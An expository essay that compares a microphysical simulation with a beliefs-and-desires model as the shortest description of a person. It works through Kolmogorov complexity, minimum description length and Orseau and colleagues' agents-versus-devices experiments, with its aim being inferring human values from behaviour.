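# Physics simulation versus beliefs and desires as the shortest description of a human

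## The question and the ideas it rests on

Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers all try to infer what people want from what they do. To see why this is hard, suppose a learner, human or machine, watches one person choose three meals a day for a year from the same canteen menu of sixteen dishes, eight of which contain meat. The person chooses a meat dish at eleven of the 1,095 meals. The learner must then state what the person wants, because it will order the person's meals from then on.

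The choices could mean that the person wants to avoid meat, likes meat but finds it too expensive, or is following a doctor's orders. The eleven exceptions are even harder to explain. Suppose all eleven were onion soup, which the cook makes with beef stock. Someone who wrongly thinks the soup is meatless and someone who likes it enough to make an exception would leave the same entries, but a helpful learner should stop ordering it for the first person and keep ordering it for the second. To tell them apart, the learner needs a model that represents wants and beliefs separately, so that an act can count as a mistake.

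A model can predict very well without containing beliefs or desires. A table of how often the person took each dish on each weekday can forecast next week's lunches fairly well, and it contains no desires. A simulation of every particle in the person and the canteen would forecast them perfectly, setting quantum chance aside, but finding the person's desires in it would take a good deal of further work. So there is no obvious reason to expect a learner that judges models by fit, or by fit and brevity together, to end up with the kind it needs, one that contains beliefs and desires. Whether it does depends on whether a description of a human being that simulates physics is shorter than one that works from beliefs and desires.

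### Two ways of predicting a person

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who introduced the notion of an intentional system in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and came to distinguish three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) defines the physical stance as determining a thing's physical constitution, down to the microphysical level if necessary, and whatever is acting on it, then using the laws of physics to predict the outcome for any input. Laplace imagined doing this for the whole universe, and a cook does it on a small scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and predicts that a thing will behave as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set hour.

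To use the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Under Dennett's rules, the predictor credits the agent with believing the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, built mostly from true beliefs. For example, someone may wrongly think a soup is a vegetable dish because the menu lists it under vegetables and the menu is usually right. For desires, the predictor starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, then adds whatever the agent believes is the best means to these. Speech allows much more specific attributions. Dennett doubted that anyone could attribute a desire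 for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that had not asked for them.

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, put the core of this in one line: expect an agent to behave in ways that would bring about its goals if its beliefs were true. They also imagine a scientist who has the physical stance and nothing else. Psychologists ask children where a doll named Sally will look for a marble that another doll moved while she was away. The imaginary scientist doesn't even fail this test, because "look for" means nothing to her; she could only consider which box the Sally object's path will bring it closer to. (McGregor and Chrisley go on to argue that certain kinds of evidence would lead her to something resembling beliefs and goals anyway, so she is not a permanent example of a predictor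 without them.)

On Dennett's view, attributing beliefs and desires to something implies almost nothing about its inner workings. Stich, a critic of Dennett, illustrates this in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) with Dennett's own example of two robots that behave like a woman named Mary. One closely copies her internal processes and the other arrives at the same actions by a quite different computation, yet Mary's beliefs and desires predict both equally well. An intentional description here means a program that produces behaviour from beliefs, desires and a rule for choosing actions. Such a program can be a candidate for the shortest description of a human without copying the brain, as long as it produces the same behaviour.

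The stance is more useful for some things than for others. Dennett observed that a lectern could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody knew that already, so the beliefs and desires add nothing. They add a great deal when predicting people, though only at a certain level of detail. They may let us forecast confidently which side a politician will take in a speech, but not the exact words. In chess, they cut a large number of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

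Dennett held that such patterns are objective, and that even Martians who could predict every particle would miss something if they overlooked them. Bennett makes a related point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and he finds it incredible that we would find in physiology something that unites these behaviours but not the rest of what the animal does.

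### Counting a description in bits

Dennett (1991) later argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than listing it item by item. Algorithmic information theory defines the shortest description precisely. A description of some data is any program, in a fixed general-purpose programming language, that prints the data and then halts. The Kolmogorov complexity of the data, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest such program, however long it runs.

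Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line loop of 43 characters prints it, which is 344 bits at eight bits a character (own count). The second string comes from tossing a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string itself will print it, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁸⁰ programs are shorter than 9,980 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a million of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings (own calculation). The third string has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other regularity, and it compresses to roughly 7,200 bits (own calculation, from the standard entropy formula). A year of somebody's meals is presumably most like the third string.

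The universal prior makes brevity a rule of inference by giving more credence to shorter programs. Each program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The probability of a piece of data is the sum of the weights of all programs that print it. To keep the total at or below one, the language must not allow any complete program to be the beginning of another. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the coding theorem: K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, equals −log₂ of the probability of x, up to a constant. Preferring data with short descriptions is therefore nearly the same as preferring data that are probable under the universal prior.

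The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives Kolmogorov's 1965 version, which states that there is a description method V such that, for every other computable method φ, some constant c satisfies K_V(y) ≤ K_φ(y) + c for every object y. This holds because a program for V can consist of an interpreter for φ followed by the program φ would have used, with c being the length of the interpreter. Any two general-purpose languages can interpret each other, so switching between them changes the shortest length by at most a constant that does not grow with the data.

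The constant can still be large. As Grünwald points out, the theorem is of little use on small samples, where the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. One language could have a single short instruction that runs the laws of physics, and another could have one that selects the best means to an end. If one description of a person were only a few hundred bits shorter than the other, switching between these languages might reverse the result, but a difference many times the length of both interpreters would remain. No program can find the shortest program for every piece of data, so real learners only approximate K.

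### A model plus its errors

People's behaviour does not repeat like the first string, so a useful description of a person usually has two parts, one for the model and one for what the model gets wrong or leaves open. Under the minimum description length principle, in the simple form Grünwald presents, the learner chooses the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to encode the data D with its help. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H). Grünwald gives the example of fitting a curve to points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point but takes many bits to write down, while a straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors. The sum is smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

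The canteen example shows the sizes involved (own calculations throughout). A model that treats all sixteen dishes as equally likely uses 4 bits for each meal, or 4,380 for the year. A second model has the person choosing meat one time in a hundred, with all dishes equally likely within the meat and meatless groups. It uses about 3 bits for each meatless meal and 9.6 for each bowl of the soup, or 3,374 in total. The first model's extra bits, about 1,006, are misfit, which is the extra length needed to encode behaviour when a model's probabilities are wrong. The second model also has to specify which dishes contain meat, which takes at most 16 bits, and how rare the exceptions are. If these additions lengthen the program by fewer than 1,006 bits, the second model gives the shorter description overall.

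The two-part sum is related to K. For any computable probability model P, *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* gives the bound K(x) ≤ K(P) − log₂ P(x), up to a constant, since one way to describe x is to describe P and then encode x with it. Conversely, *Meaningful Information* notes that the shortest description of an object can itself be a two-part code, a machine followed by the input that makes it print the object. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2008) develop an idealised version of the principle in which the universal prior determines the hypothesis's code length. Their condition is roughly that the data must look random relative to every hypothesis considered, and each hypothesis must look random relative to the prior.

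The shortest description also depends on how wide a class of models the learner considers. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that their shortest total length is at least as short as that of any other two-part code, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. The main requirement is that the class of models can express any computation. A class that wide includes physics simulators, even if nobody meant to include them.

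With a perfect simulator, all the bits would be in the first part. An intentional description may have a shorter first part, but it needs more bits in the second part to specify the dish at every meal where the person's beliefs and desires fit several dishes.

### The behaviour record and the policy

So far the data have been a behaviour record, the sequence of things one person actually did, written as bits. A policy is much larger because it covers what the person would do in response to every possible input, including inputs that never occurred. The canteen served one menu all year, but sixteen dishes allow 65,535 menus of at least one dish (own calculation), and the policy contains a choice for each. It also contains the choices the person would make if meat cost half as much, or if a waiter mentioned the beef stock.

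Inferring values needs the policy because people with different wants can have the same record for the year and differ only in those unobserved cases. If told about the stock, the person who had made a mistake would give up the soup, while the person who likes it would keep ordering it. If meat were half price, the thrifty person would start eating it, but the person with a moral objection would not. The learner will also use its conclusions in situations the record does not cover, since a person who has handed over the ordering will eventually face a new menu. A program that only replays the year can describe the record very well and still be useless for inferring values or ordering from a new menu.

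However, having the policy is not enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated the remaining difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what that human would do after any sequence of observations. He thought the problem was wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person allows perfect imitation, including the person's mistakes, and the learner can do better than imitate only if the model also identifies which behaviour is mistaken. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and imagines a superintelligence that predicts human behaviour perfectly and still concludes that humans are fully rational. According to the post, it would not be wrong, because facts about behaviour alone do not determine whether humans are rational.

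*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) raises the worry that the universe may have such a short description that the shortest program for a person's behaviour runs the laws of physics from some starting state and picks the person out of the result. A learner that prefers short programs would then have an excellent predictor that contains no beliefs or desires. The proposed remedy is to penalise computation as well as length, as Levin complexity and speed priors do. The hope is that simulating particles takes so much longer than reasoning from beliefs and desires that the learner would favour the intentional description.

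## What a microphysical description of a person must contain

A program that produces a person's behaviour by simulating physics must contain the laws of physics, a starting state and, if the laws leave anything to chance, the outcomes of the chance events. It also needs a pointer, the bits that specify where and when in the simulated universe the person is, and a decoder, which turns particle states into actions such as words or choices. A program for the person's policy, meaning how they would respond to any input, also needs an interface for feeding in inputs that the person never received.

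The length of the description depends mostly on where the simulation starts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an Alignment Forum post by the AI alignment researcher Mark Xu, lists four programs that would predict what a human types next. (The Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior.) A program could simulate the human and the local surroundings, the entire Earth, or the entire universe from the beginning of time. It could also simulate a different universe in which there is some reason to simulate ours. Xu expects simulating the whole universe to take fewer bits than simulating the Earth, because the universe began in a simpler state. Picking out the right person is easier in a local simulation, but he still thinks the shortest program might be one that simulates the universe and picks out the typing. He doesn't estimate the number of bits for any of the four programs.

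The lengths of two of these programs are worth estimating in detail. The snapshot program starts from the detailed state of the person's body or brain. The whole-universe program starts from the early universe and then locates the person.

### The length of the record

A microphysical description of a life is short only if it takes fewer bits than the full record of the person's behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate human information throughput at about 10 bits per second. They give the example of an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, to think of the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.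 Ten such decisions can select one action from about a thousand.

People process information at similar rates in very different activities. A champion speedcuber inspects a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the rate is 11.8 bits per second. The rate is 4.9 for record-setting memorisation of binary digits, about 10 for professional StarCraft, and 28 to 45 for reading. At 10 bits per second, 80 years of 16-hour days would produce a record of about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or two gigabytes (own calculation).

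The estimate covers only differences that matter to the task. Zheng and Meister treat the force and duration of a keystroke as noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the measure in the same way, counting a different key as information because it changes the outcome. Critics object mainly to how much this leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts posture alone at about 465 bits per second. At that rate, the record would be about 8 × 10¹¹ bits (own calculation). He was writing for Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an interest in high figures.

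The bit count also depends on the unit chosen. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds but about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister also say that people need the full ten bits per second only in worst-case situations, so a real life would produce fewer bits. But one bit per character assumes a code that already exploits the regularities of English. A plain code with five bits per letter would make the typist's record five times as long. For words and choices, 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits is probably right to within about a factor of ten.

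### Starting from the person

A list of every atom in the body would be far too long. A 70 kg body, treated as water, contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so even at one bit per atom the list would be 4 × 10¹⁷ times as long as the record. The standard entropy of liquid water, which reflects how many microscopic arrangements are possible at a given temperature and pressure, suggests about 12 bits per molecule, or 3 × 10²⁸ bits for the body (own calculations).

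Most of this detail may be unnecessary. A program could specify the structure of the brain and then use a short rule to scatter the atoms in a random-looking way consistent with that structure. Losing the exact position of each water molecule adds to the misfit only if the person's behaviour depends on it.

Synapses, the connections between neurons, make up the largest part of the structure. Zheng and Meister count about 10¹⁴ of them and use an earlier estimate that the strength of each takes about 5 bits to specify, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. This is about 30,000 times the record, and still more than 600 times the record at Angle's rate (own calculations). *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the textbook range as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so the total could be ten times higher. The program must also specify which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron out of 8.6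 × 10¹⁰ takes about 36 bits (own calculation), though a code that took advantage of the many local connections would need fewer.

However, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the shortest description of the brain, and a list of its synapses may be far from the shortest. Zheng and Meister call their figure a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a viable brain. They get a much smaller upper bound by adding the information a brain could get from the genome to what it could get from learning. The genome contributes at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would add about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The total, 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, is only about twice the size of the record.

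A possible objection is that experience shapes the brain through channels that bypass conscious perception. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised. Even if the kittens' brains had fully adapted to a range of orientations of about 40 degrees instead of 180, they would have gained only about two bits. But this is only one case, and it leaves out any accidents of growth that affect later behaviour. The lower bound also assumes a program that can grow a working brain from a genome and a stream of experience, and Zheng and Meister do not estimate its length.

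Starting the snapshot earlier, at the fertilised egg, would take more than the genome, which is only about a third as long as the record. A physics simulation has to start from a physical state, and a fertilised egg a tenth of a millimetre across contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms (own calculation). A short rule could fill in many of these too, but the program would still need a description of the egg's chemistry and the mother's body.

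Every snapshot also needs a description of the person's surroundings, because people respond to what they see and hear. The senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ bits over the waking hours of 80 years (own calculation). Much of this would compress, but the program must either contain it or simulate whatever produced it. A learner that has recorded the inputs and only has to predict the responses would not need to encode them. In that case, a program that grew the person from the genome might be shorter than the record, if growth took few bits to describe and left little to chance. This is unproven, and without such a program, writing out the record takes fewer bits than any version that uses a snapshot.

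### Starting from the early universe

Simulating more of the surroundings makes the description longer at first. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms (own calculation). In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates that the matter in the universe today could store up to 10⁹⁰ bits. The description gets shorter only if the simulation starts early enough that everything was still simple.

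Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, argues that the universe could plausibly have started in a state with a short description. He compares it to a picture of the Mandelbrot set, which looks endlessly intricate although a program of a few lines can draw it. Cosmologists usually describe the early variations in the density of matter as random, with the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. The whole collection of possible variations can then be described by a single function for how the densities at two points are related at each distance. Tegmark supposes that the early quantum state was about as easy to describe. A program simulating the universe would then need only that state and the Hamiltonian, which determines how the state changes over time.

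| Starting state | Approximate size in bits | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Genome and a century of learning | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 |
| Strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 30,000 |
| Every atom in the body | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Every atom in the Earth, at one bit each | 10⁵⁰ | about 10⁴⁰ |
| All matter in the universe today, at most | 10⁹⁰ | about 10⁸⁰ |
| Early universe | small if Tegmark is right; he gives no count | far below 1 |

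Tegmark assumes, without proof, that the universe began in a simple state. He says physicists know virtually nothing about the first instants, when quantum gravity would have mattered. If the universe began in a complicated state, the program simulating it would have to include those complications.

He also doesn't count the bits in the laws. Xu gives figures for a toy case, Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu guesses that a version with a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, plus a rule for reading out a result, would take about 16 bytes. Real physics would take more, since giving each of its roughly 25 measured constants to 30 decimal places would alone take about 2,500 bits (own calculation, for illustration). The exact figure hardly matters for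 a whole lifetime, because even a million bits of laws would be less than 0.01% of the record.

The simulation would take an extremely long time to run, but this does not affect K. Tegmark argues that the quantum state of the whole universe does not evolve chaotically. A program needs more and more digits to follow a chaotic system, because such systems magnify small errors. But it could compute the universe's quantum state to any chosen accuracy in a finite number of steps, and a short formula for the starting state can supply as many digits as the calculation needs.

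### Finding the person

The pointer needs only about 326 bits to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe and one second of its history. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light-years, so its volume is about 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, and picking out one of these takes 268 bits. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, and picking out one second takes another 59 bits (own calculation from standard cosmological values, with the total added before rounding).

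Cruder inputs barely change this figure. Lloyd (2002) approximates the volume as the cube of the distance light travels in the age of the universe, while noting that the true horizon is somewhat further away. That volume and the age he uses in the Edge piece, about 13 billion years, give 318 bits (own calculation). Specifying the location to a cubic millimetre and a millisecond adds only 40 bits. The program needs to locate the person only once, provided the decoder can follow the body from then on.

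A pointer this short contains no information about what the person is like. Kosoy and Appel make this point from the agent's perspective in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a proposed theory of how an agent should reason about a physical world that contains it. Before it has any data, a learner with the usual preference for short descriptions finds it about equally plausible that it is a robot or a random clump of dust in outer space.

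Space may extend far beyond what anyone can observe. Each doubling of the volume adds one bit to the address needed to locate a person, so a universe 10¹⁰⁰ times larger would add only 332 bits (own calculation). Xu notes that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, but there is no reason to expect a person's address to be one of them. In an infinite universe, no fixed address length is enough for every location, but each location still has a finite address if the program has an origin to measure from.

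Simulating a much larger universe does not shorten the description if that universe merely contains every possible record somewhere. Suppose that chance arranges matter differently in each region and that every possible record of n bits is equally likely to appear. Finding a particular record would mean searching about 2ⁿ regions, and an address among 2ⁿ regions takes about n bits, so the program would be no shorter than one that printed the record. The address can be much shorter than the record only if the laws and the starting state largely determine what happens there.

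### Selecting the history that occurred

If the laws of physics are deterministic and the universe's starting state is simple, the person's birth and every meal choice follow from the laws and that state, so specifying them takes no extra bits. The whole-universe description then consists of short laws, a short starting state, a pointer of a few hundred bits to locate the person, and the decoder.

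Random quantum outcomes may lengthen the description of the universe. In Tegmark's example, a woman named Angélica prepares n silver atoms so that each is equally likely to give "up" or "down" when she measures its spin, then writes the results as a string of 0s and 1s. On the traditional view, each measurement makes the quantum state collapse at random to one outcome. Tegmark accepts that each measurement would then add one bit to the description, because nothing in the earlier state determined the result.

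Tegmark uses the many-worlds interpretation, in which no collapse occurs. The final state contains a branch for every possible string, and in each branch an Angélica has written that string down. All the branches together still have a short description. Tegmark thinks the visible universe arose in a similar way. The uncertainty principle ruled out a perfectly even early universe, and gravity magnified tiny quantum variations until different branches had planets in different places. The universe looks far more complicated than it is because nobody sees the other branches.

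A behaviour record takes the same number of bits to describe under the two interpretations. A program that prints what one Angélica wrote needs n bits to specify the string, whether those bits list random outcomes or select a branch. Tegmark argues that the whole universe has a short description, but he also says that describing any one branch takes an enormous amount of information, and a behaviour record belongs to one branch.

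Ćirković makes a related reply in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, arguing that physics deals only with the information within a single branch. He compares Tegmark's universe to Borges's Library of Babel, where a simple rule generates all the books but any one of them may need a very long description. On Tegmark's view, a painting by Bruegel was present in the early universe only in the useless sense that a particular book is present in the library's rule. Ćirković also doubts the physics. Tegmark's argument requires the branches to remain completely separate, and it fails if quantum states collapse or if black holes destroy information as they evaporate. These doubts concern whether the universe as a whole has a short description. The Library of Babel comparison matters more here because it would apply even if Tegmark were right about everything else.

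The number of bits needed for the selection depends on how strongly quantum events affect what people do. The program can ignore any event that makes no difference to the record. For the rest, it can use the laws to calculate the probability p of the record at the place and time the pointer gives, and then specify the record in −log₂ p bits. If only one in a thousand of the record's bits depended on quantum chance, with everything else fixed, the selection would take about 1.7 × 10⁷ bits. If all of them did, it would take as many bits as the record itself, and simulating physics would save nothing.

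The description must also specify the outcomes of chance events before the person's birth. If quantum events settled which of roughly a hundred million sperm reached an egg, each conception in the person's ancestry could add up to 27 bits (own calculation), and so could each conception in the ancestry of the people whose words and actions the person responded to. Neither Tegmark nor Ćirković estimates the total for a human life, and it is the most uncertain item in the whole-universe version. The length of the record limits this total, because once selecting a history takes more bits than the record, a program that prints the record outright is shorter.

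### Reading actions out of particles

The pointer only locates a region full of particles, so the program still needs a decoder to turn them into the printed words "vegetable curry" or "onion soup". Xu doesn't count the bits this would take, but expects picking out the typing to be very complicated and to make the total complexity quite high. Kosoy and Appel use "bridge rules" to mean the pointer and decoder together with the rules for translating in the other direction. They don't count the bits either, but think bridge rules probably take more to describe than the laws of physics and fewer than the state of the universe.

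The judgement is plausible because the same laws apply to every particle, while no simple physical pattern identifies an action. A person can order soup by speaking, pointing, ticking a box or nodding when the waiter suggests it. In the Game of Life, by contrast, Xu's reading rule samples one cell at regular intervals, which he thinks would take at most two bytes to specify.

The decoder also needs a rule for ignoring the physical differences that the record leaves out. Zheng and Meister reach 10 bits per second only by separating each action from its noisy variations, so that a hard keystroke and a soft one count as the same letter. Recording muscle movements instead would simplify the decoder but make the record much longer.

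Pointing to stored data instead would avoid most of this difficulty. Any record that a learner can use exists somewhere as physical data, perhaps as electric charges on a disk, and the decoder would only have to convert those charges into bits. Pointing to a patch of the disk 100 nanometres across takes about 70 bits more than pointing to a cubic metre (own calculation). The program would also need to specify how the disk arranges its files, but it would not have to recognise speech or gestures. This program would be an even less useful description of the person, because it would work just as well for a disk full of weather reports.

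Whether the decoder's size matters depends on the length of the record. A ten-megabyte decoder would take up about half a per cent of a lifetime's record. But the model that specified which dishes contain meat encoded the year of canteen meals in only 3,374 bits, excluding the model itself. If the laws took 2,500 bits and the pointer 326, fewer than 600 would remain for the starting state, the chance events and a decoder that can distinguish curry from soup. A microphysical description can save bits only on a record long enough to offset the bits that its fixed parts require.

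### From a record to a policy

Writing everything out loses its advantage when the description must cover a policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. If the person's response could depend on just a thousand yes-or-no details of a situation, a complete table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹, and the senses take in about a billion bits every second. Although a list of every atom in the body is an absurdly long way to describe one life, it is a very compact description of a policy because it is far shorter than such a table.

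The program also needs an interface, because a simulation run without intervention produces only what actually happened. To predict what the person would order from a new menu, the program must change the simulated light reaching the eyes, or the signals leaving the eyes, and then continue the simulation. Kosoy and Appel's bridge rules also work in both directions, because their agent has to translate physical states into its observations and its actions into physical changes.

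None of the works on simulated universes discussed here gives a bit count for such an interface, but the number of cones, the receptors for colour vision, gives a rough ceiling for vision. Zheng and Meister put it at 6 million in each eye. Listing the positions of all 12 million to within a micrometre would take about 56 bits per cone, or 7 × 10⁸ bits in total (own calculation). A rule that identified cones by their pigment would probably be far shorter. The program would also need a rule for turning a menu into a pattern of light, and similar rules for the other senses.

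A program that describes a person's policy doesn't have to specify how random events would turn out after each hypothetical input, because a policy can give probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance of ordering the curry. But it does have to select a history that produced the right person. That selection must fix every feature of the brain that could affect a response to any input, whereas a record needs only a history that leads to the same actions. If quantum chance shaped most of those features, the whole-universe version would need about as many bits to select the brain as the shortest snapshot version needs to describe it. The whole-universe version keeps a large advantage only to the extent that the laws and a simple starting state determined what the person would be like.

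## Comparing the two descriptions by length alone

An intentional description also has parts that can be counted in the same way. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) wrote one out in full in *Agents and Devices* to compare it with a mechanical description of the same behaviour. They consider any system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step.

Their agent has an environment model, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation based on everything the agent has seen and done. This model represents the agent's beliefs. It can be wrong, and the agent can revise it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. A utility function scores each history between 0 and 1. For each available action, the agent calculates the expected total utility from then on, giving less weight to later steps, and prefers the action with the highest total.

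People don't always take the best option, so the agent also has an error rate, ε. With probability 1 − ε it takes a best action, choosing evenly among ties, and with probability ε it takes one of the others at random. Since the learner doesn't know ε, Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose that each of T moves offers A options, that exactly one option is best for a goal u, and that e of the moves are errors. Their equation then reduces to

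P(moves | u) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, e) × 1/(A − 1)^e

where C(T, e) is the number of ways to choose e moves out of T.

Suppose an agent with one of four possible goals makes 100 moves, choosing among four options each time, and five of the moves are errors (all figures for this example are own calculations). A plain list of the moves takes 200 bits. Describing them by the agent's goal and errors takes about 43 bits: 2 to name the goal, 6.7 to state the number of errors (anything from 0 to 100), 26.2 to say which moves were errors, and 7.9 to say which wrong option the agent took each time. With 20 errors the agent description takes 109 bits, and with 64 to 86 errors it is longer than the plain list. Above 86 errors it is shorter again, because an agent that almost never makes the best move is also predictable.

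The 43 bits don't include the map, the list of goals or the planner, which is the code that works out the best move. These add the same number of bits however many moves are described, as the laws of physics do in a microphysical description. A planner of even 200 bits would cancel the saving on 100 moves, but it would hardly matter on a million.

The same equation gives 3,381 bits for the year of canteen meals if the person wants to avoid meat and knows what is in every dish, so that the eleven bowls of soup are errors. If the person wrongly believes that the soup is meatless, it gives 3,481 bits, even though there are no errors (own calculations). The second description is longer because the rule for ties spreads the choices evenly over nine acceptable dishes, which predicts about 122 bowls of soup. Adding that the person rarely fancies soup would fix this. But then "rarely fancies soup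 and thinks it meatless" and "avoids meat but sometimes gives in to the soup" could assign the same probability to every meal, and the record would give no reason to prefer either.

### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices, which map inputs directly to outputs and have no goals. The learner gives the two classes equal credence at the start. If M_g is the probability that the whole class of agents assigns to the observed outputs, and M_d is the probability from the class of devices, Bayes' rule gives

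P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Each bit by which the agent description is shorter therefore doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent knows the map and wants to reach one of the balloons. A device sees only what is in front of it (one of six kinds of cell) and remembers its last move, so it has 24 situations to respond to. The learner estimates the device's response to each situation from the moves so far, so it doesn't need the full table of responses in advance. The paper reports its results in natural-log units; the results table gives them in bits (own conversion).

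| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The results mostly match what a person would say. The trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by about 940 to one. Even the very roundabout trip to the blue balloon counts as purposeful, because few reactive rules would lead there. Random movement takes slightly more bits to encode with either description than as a plain list of moves.

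The triangle that switched balloons looks like an agent only because the learner allowed goals to change. Holding the goal fixed raised the length of the agent description from 44 bits to 133, well above the 93 bits of the device description. Under the rule for changes, the goal switches at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so encoding a change takes log₂(t + 1) bits, plus the bits that specify the new goal.

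Orseau and colleagues chose these small classes by hand, and the comparison depends on them. The devices are closer to what Dennett called the design stance, which the paper sets aside, than to simulations of physics. The experiments therefore compare goals with simple reflexes, not with physics. The agents' errors also differ from most human errors. A weak chess player wants to win but loses in quite regular ways, such as repeatedly overlooking the same kind of fork. The equation treats each repetition as a separate random error and adds bits for it. False beliefs in the environment model could explain many such errors with a fixed number of bits, but the agents in these experiments have no false beliefs.

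With only four goals allowed, the learner also cannot invent a goal to suit the behaviour. A goal that values every outcome equally would make every move optimal, but it would not shorten the description. The agent would choose evenly among all four moves, so each move would still take two bits, as in the list. If any goal were allowed, the learner could pick the goal of making exactly the moves that the triangle made. Stating that goal takes as many bits as stating the moves, so if the learner counts the length of goals, this does not shorten the description of a single record, though a similar trick is a problem for whole policies.

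A longer record of behavior can change which description is shorter. One of the paper's examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But the goal of winning rarely singles out one move. Suppose it narrows each choice to six equally likely moves, the network makes 100 moves a game, and the weights take 10⁸ bits to list (all three are assumptions). Specifying the network's actual moves then takes about 260 bits per game in addition to the goal. The goal gives the shorter description for about the first 390,000 games, and the list of weights does after that (own calculation).

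### More varied situations

A description in terms of goals can also do well merely because the situations it covers are alike. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. In an ordinary house, the thermostat behaves as if it wanted the house to be warm. But if someone puts a hot lamp beside its sensor, the house goes cold while the thermostat does nothing. An accurate model then has to describe the thermostat as wanting warmth around the sensor. If someone replaces the sensor with a battery that supplies the same voltage, the model has to describe the thermostat as wanting to close a switch whenever one voltage is lower than another. A circuit diagram would describe that just as well without mentioning wants.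 As the range of situations widens, an accurate model becomes more concrete and less like a description of an agent.

Beliefs and desires alone don't predict everything a person does. Someone who seems to want nourishment will also drink artificially sweetened lemonade, so it is more accurate to model the person as wanting sweetness. But no list of wants predicts what the person does under a general anaesthetic, so a model that covers that case needs some chemistry.

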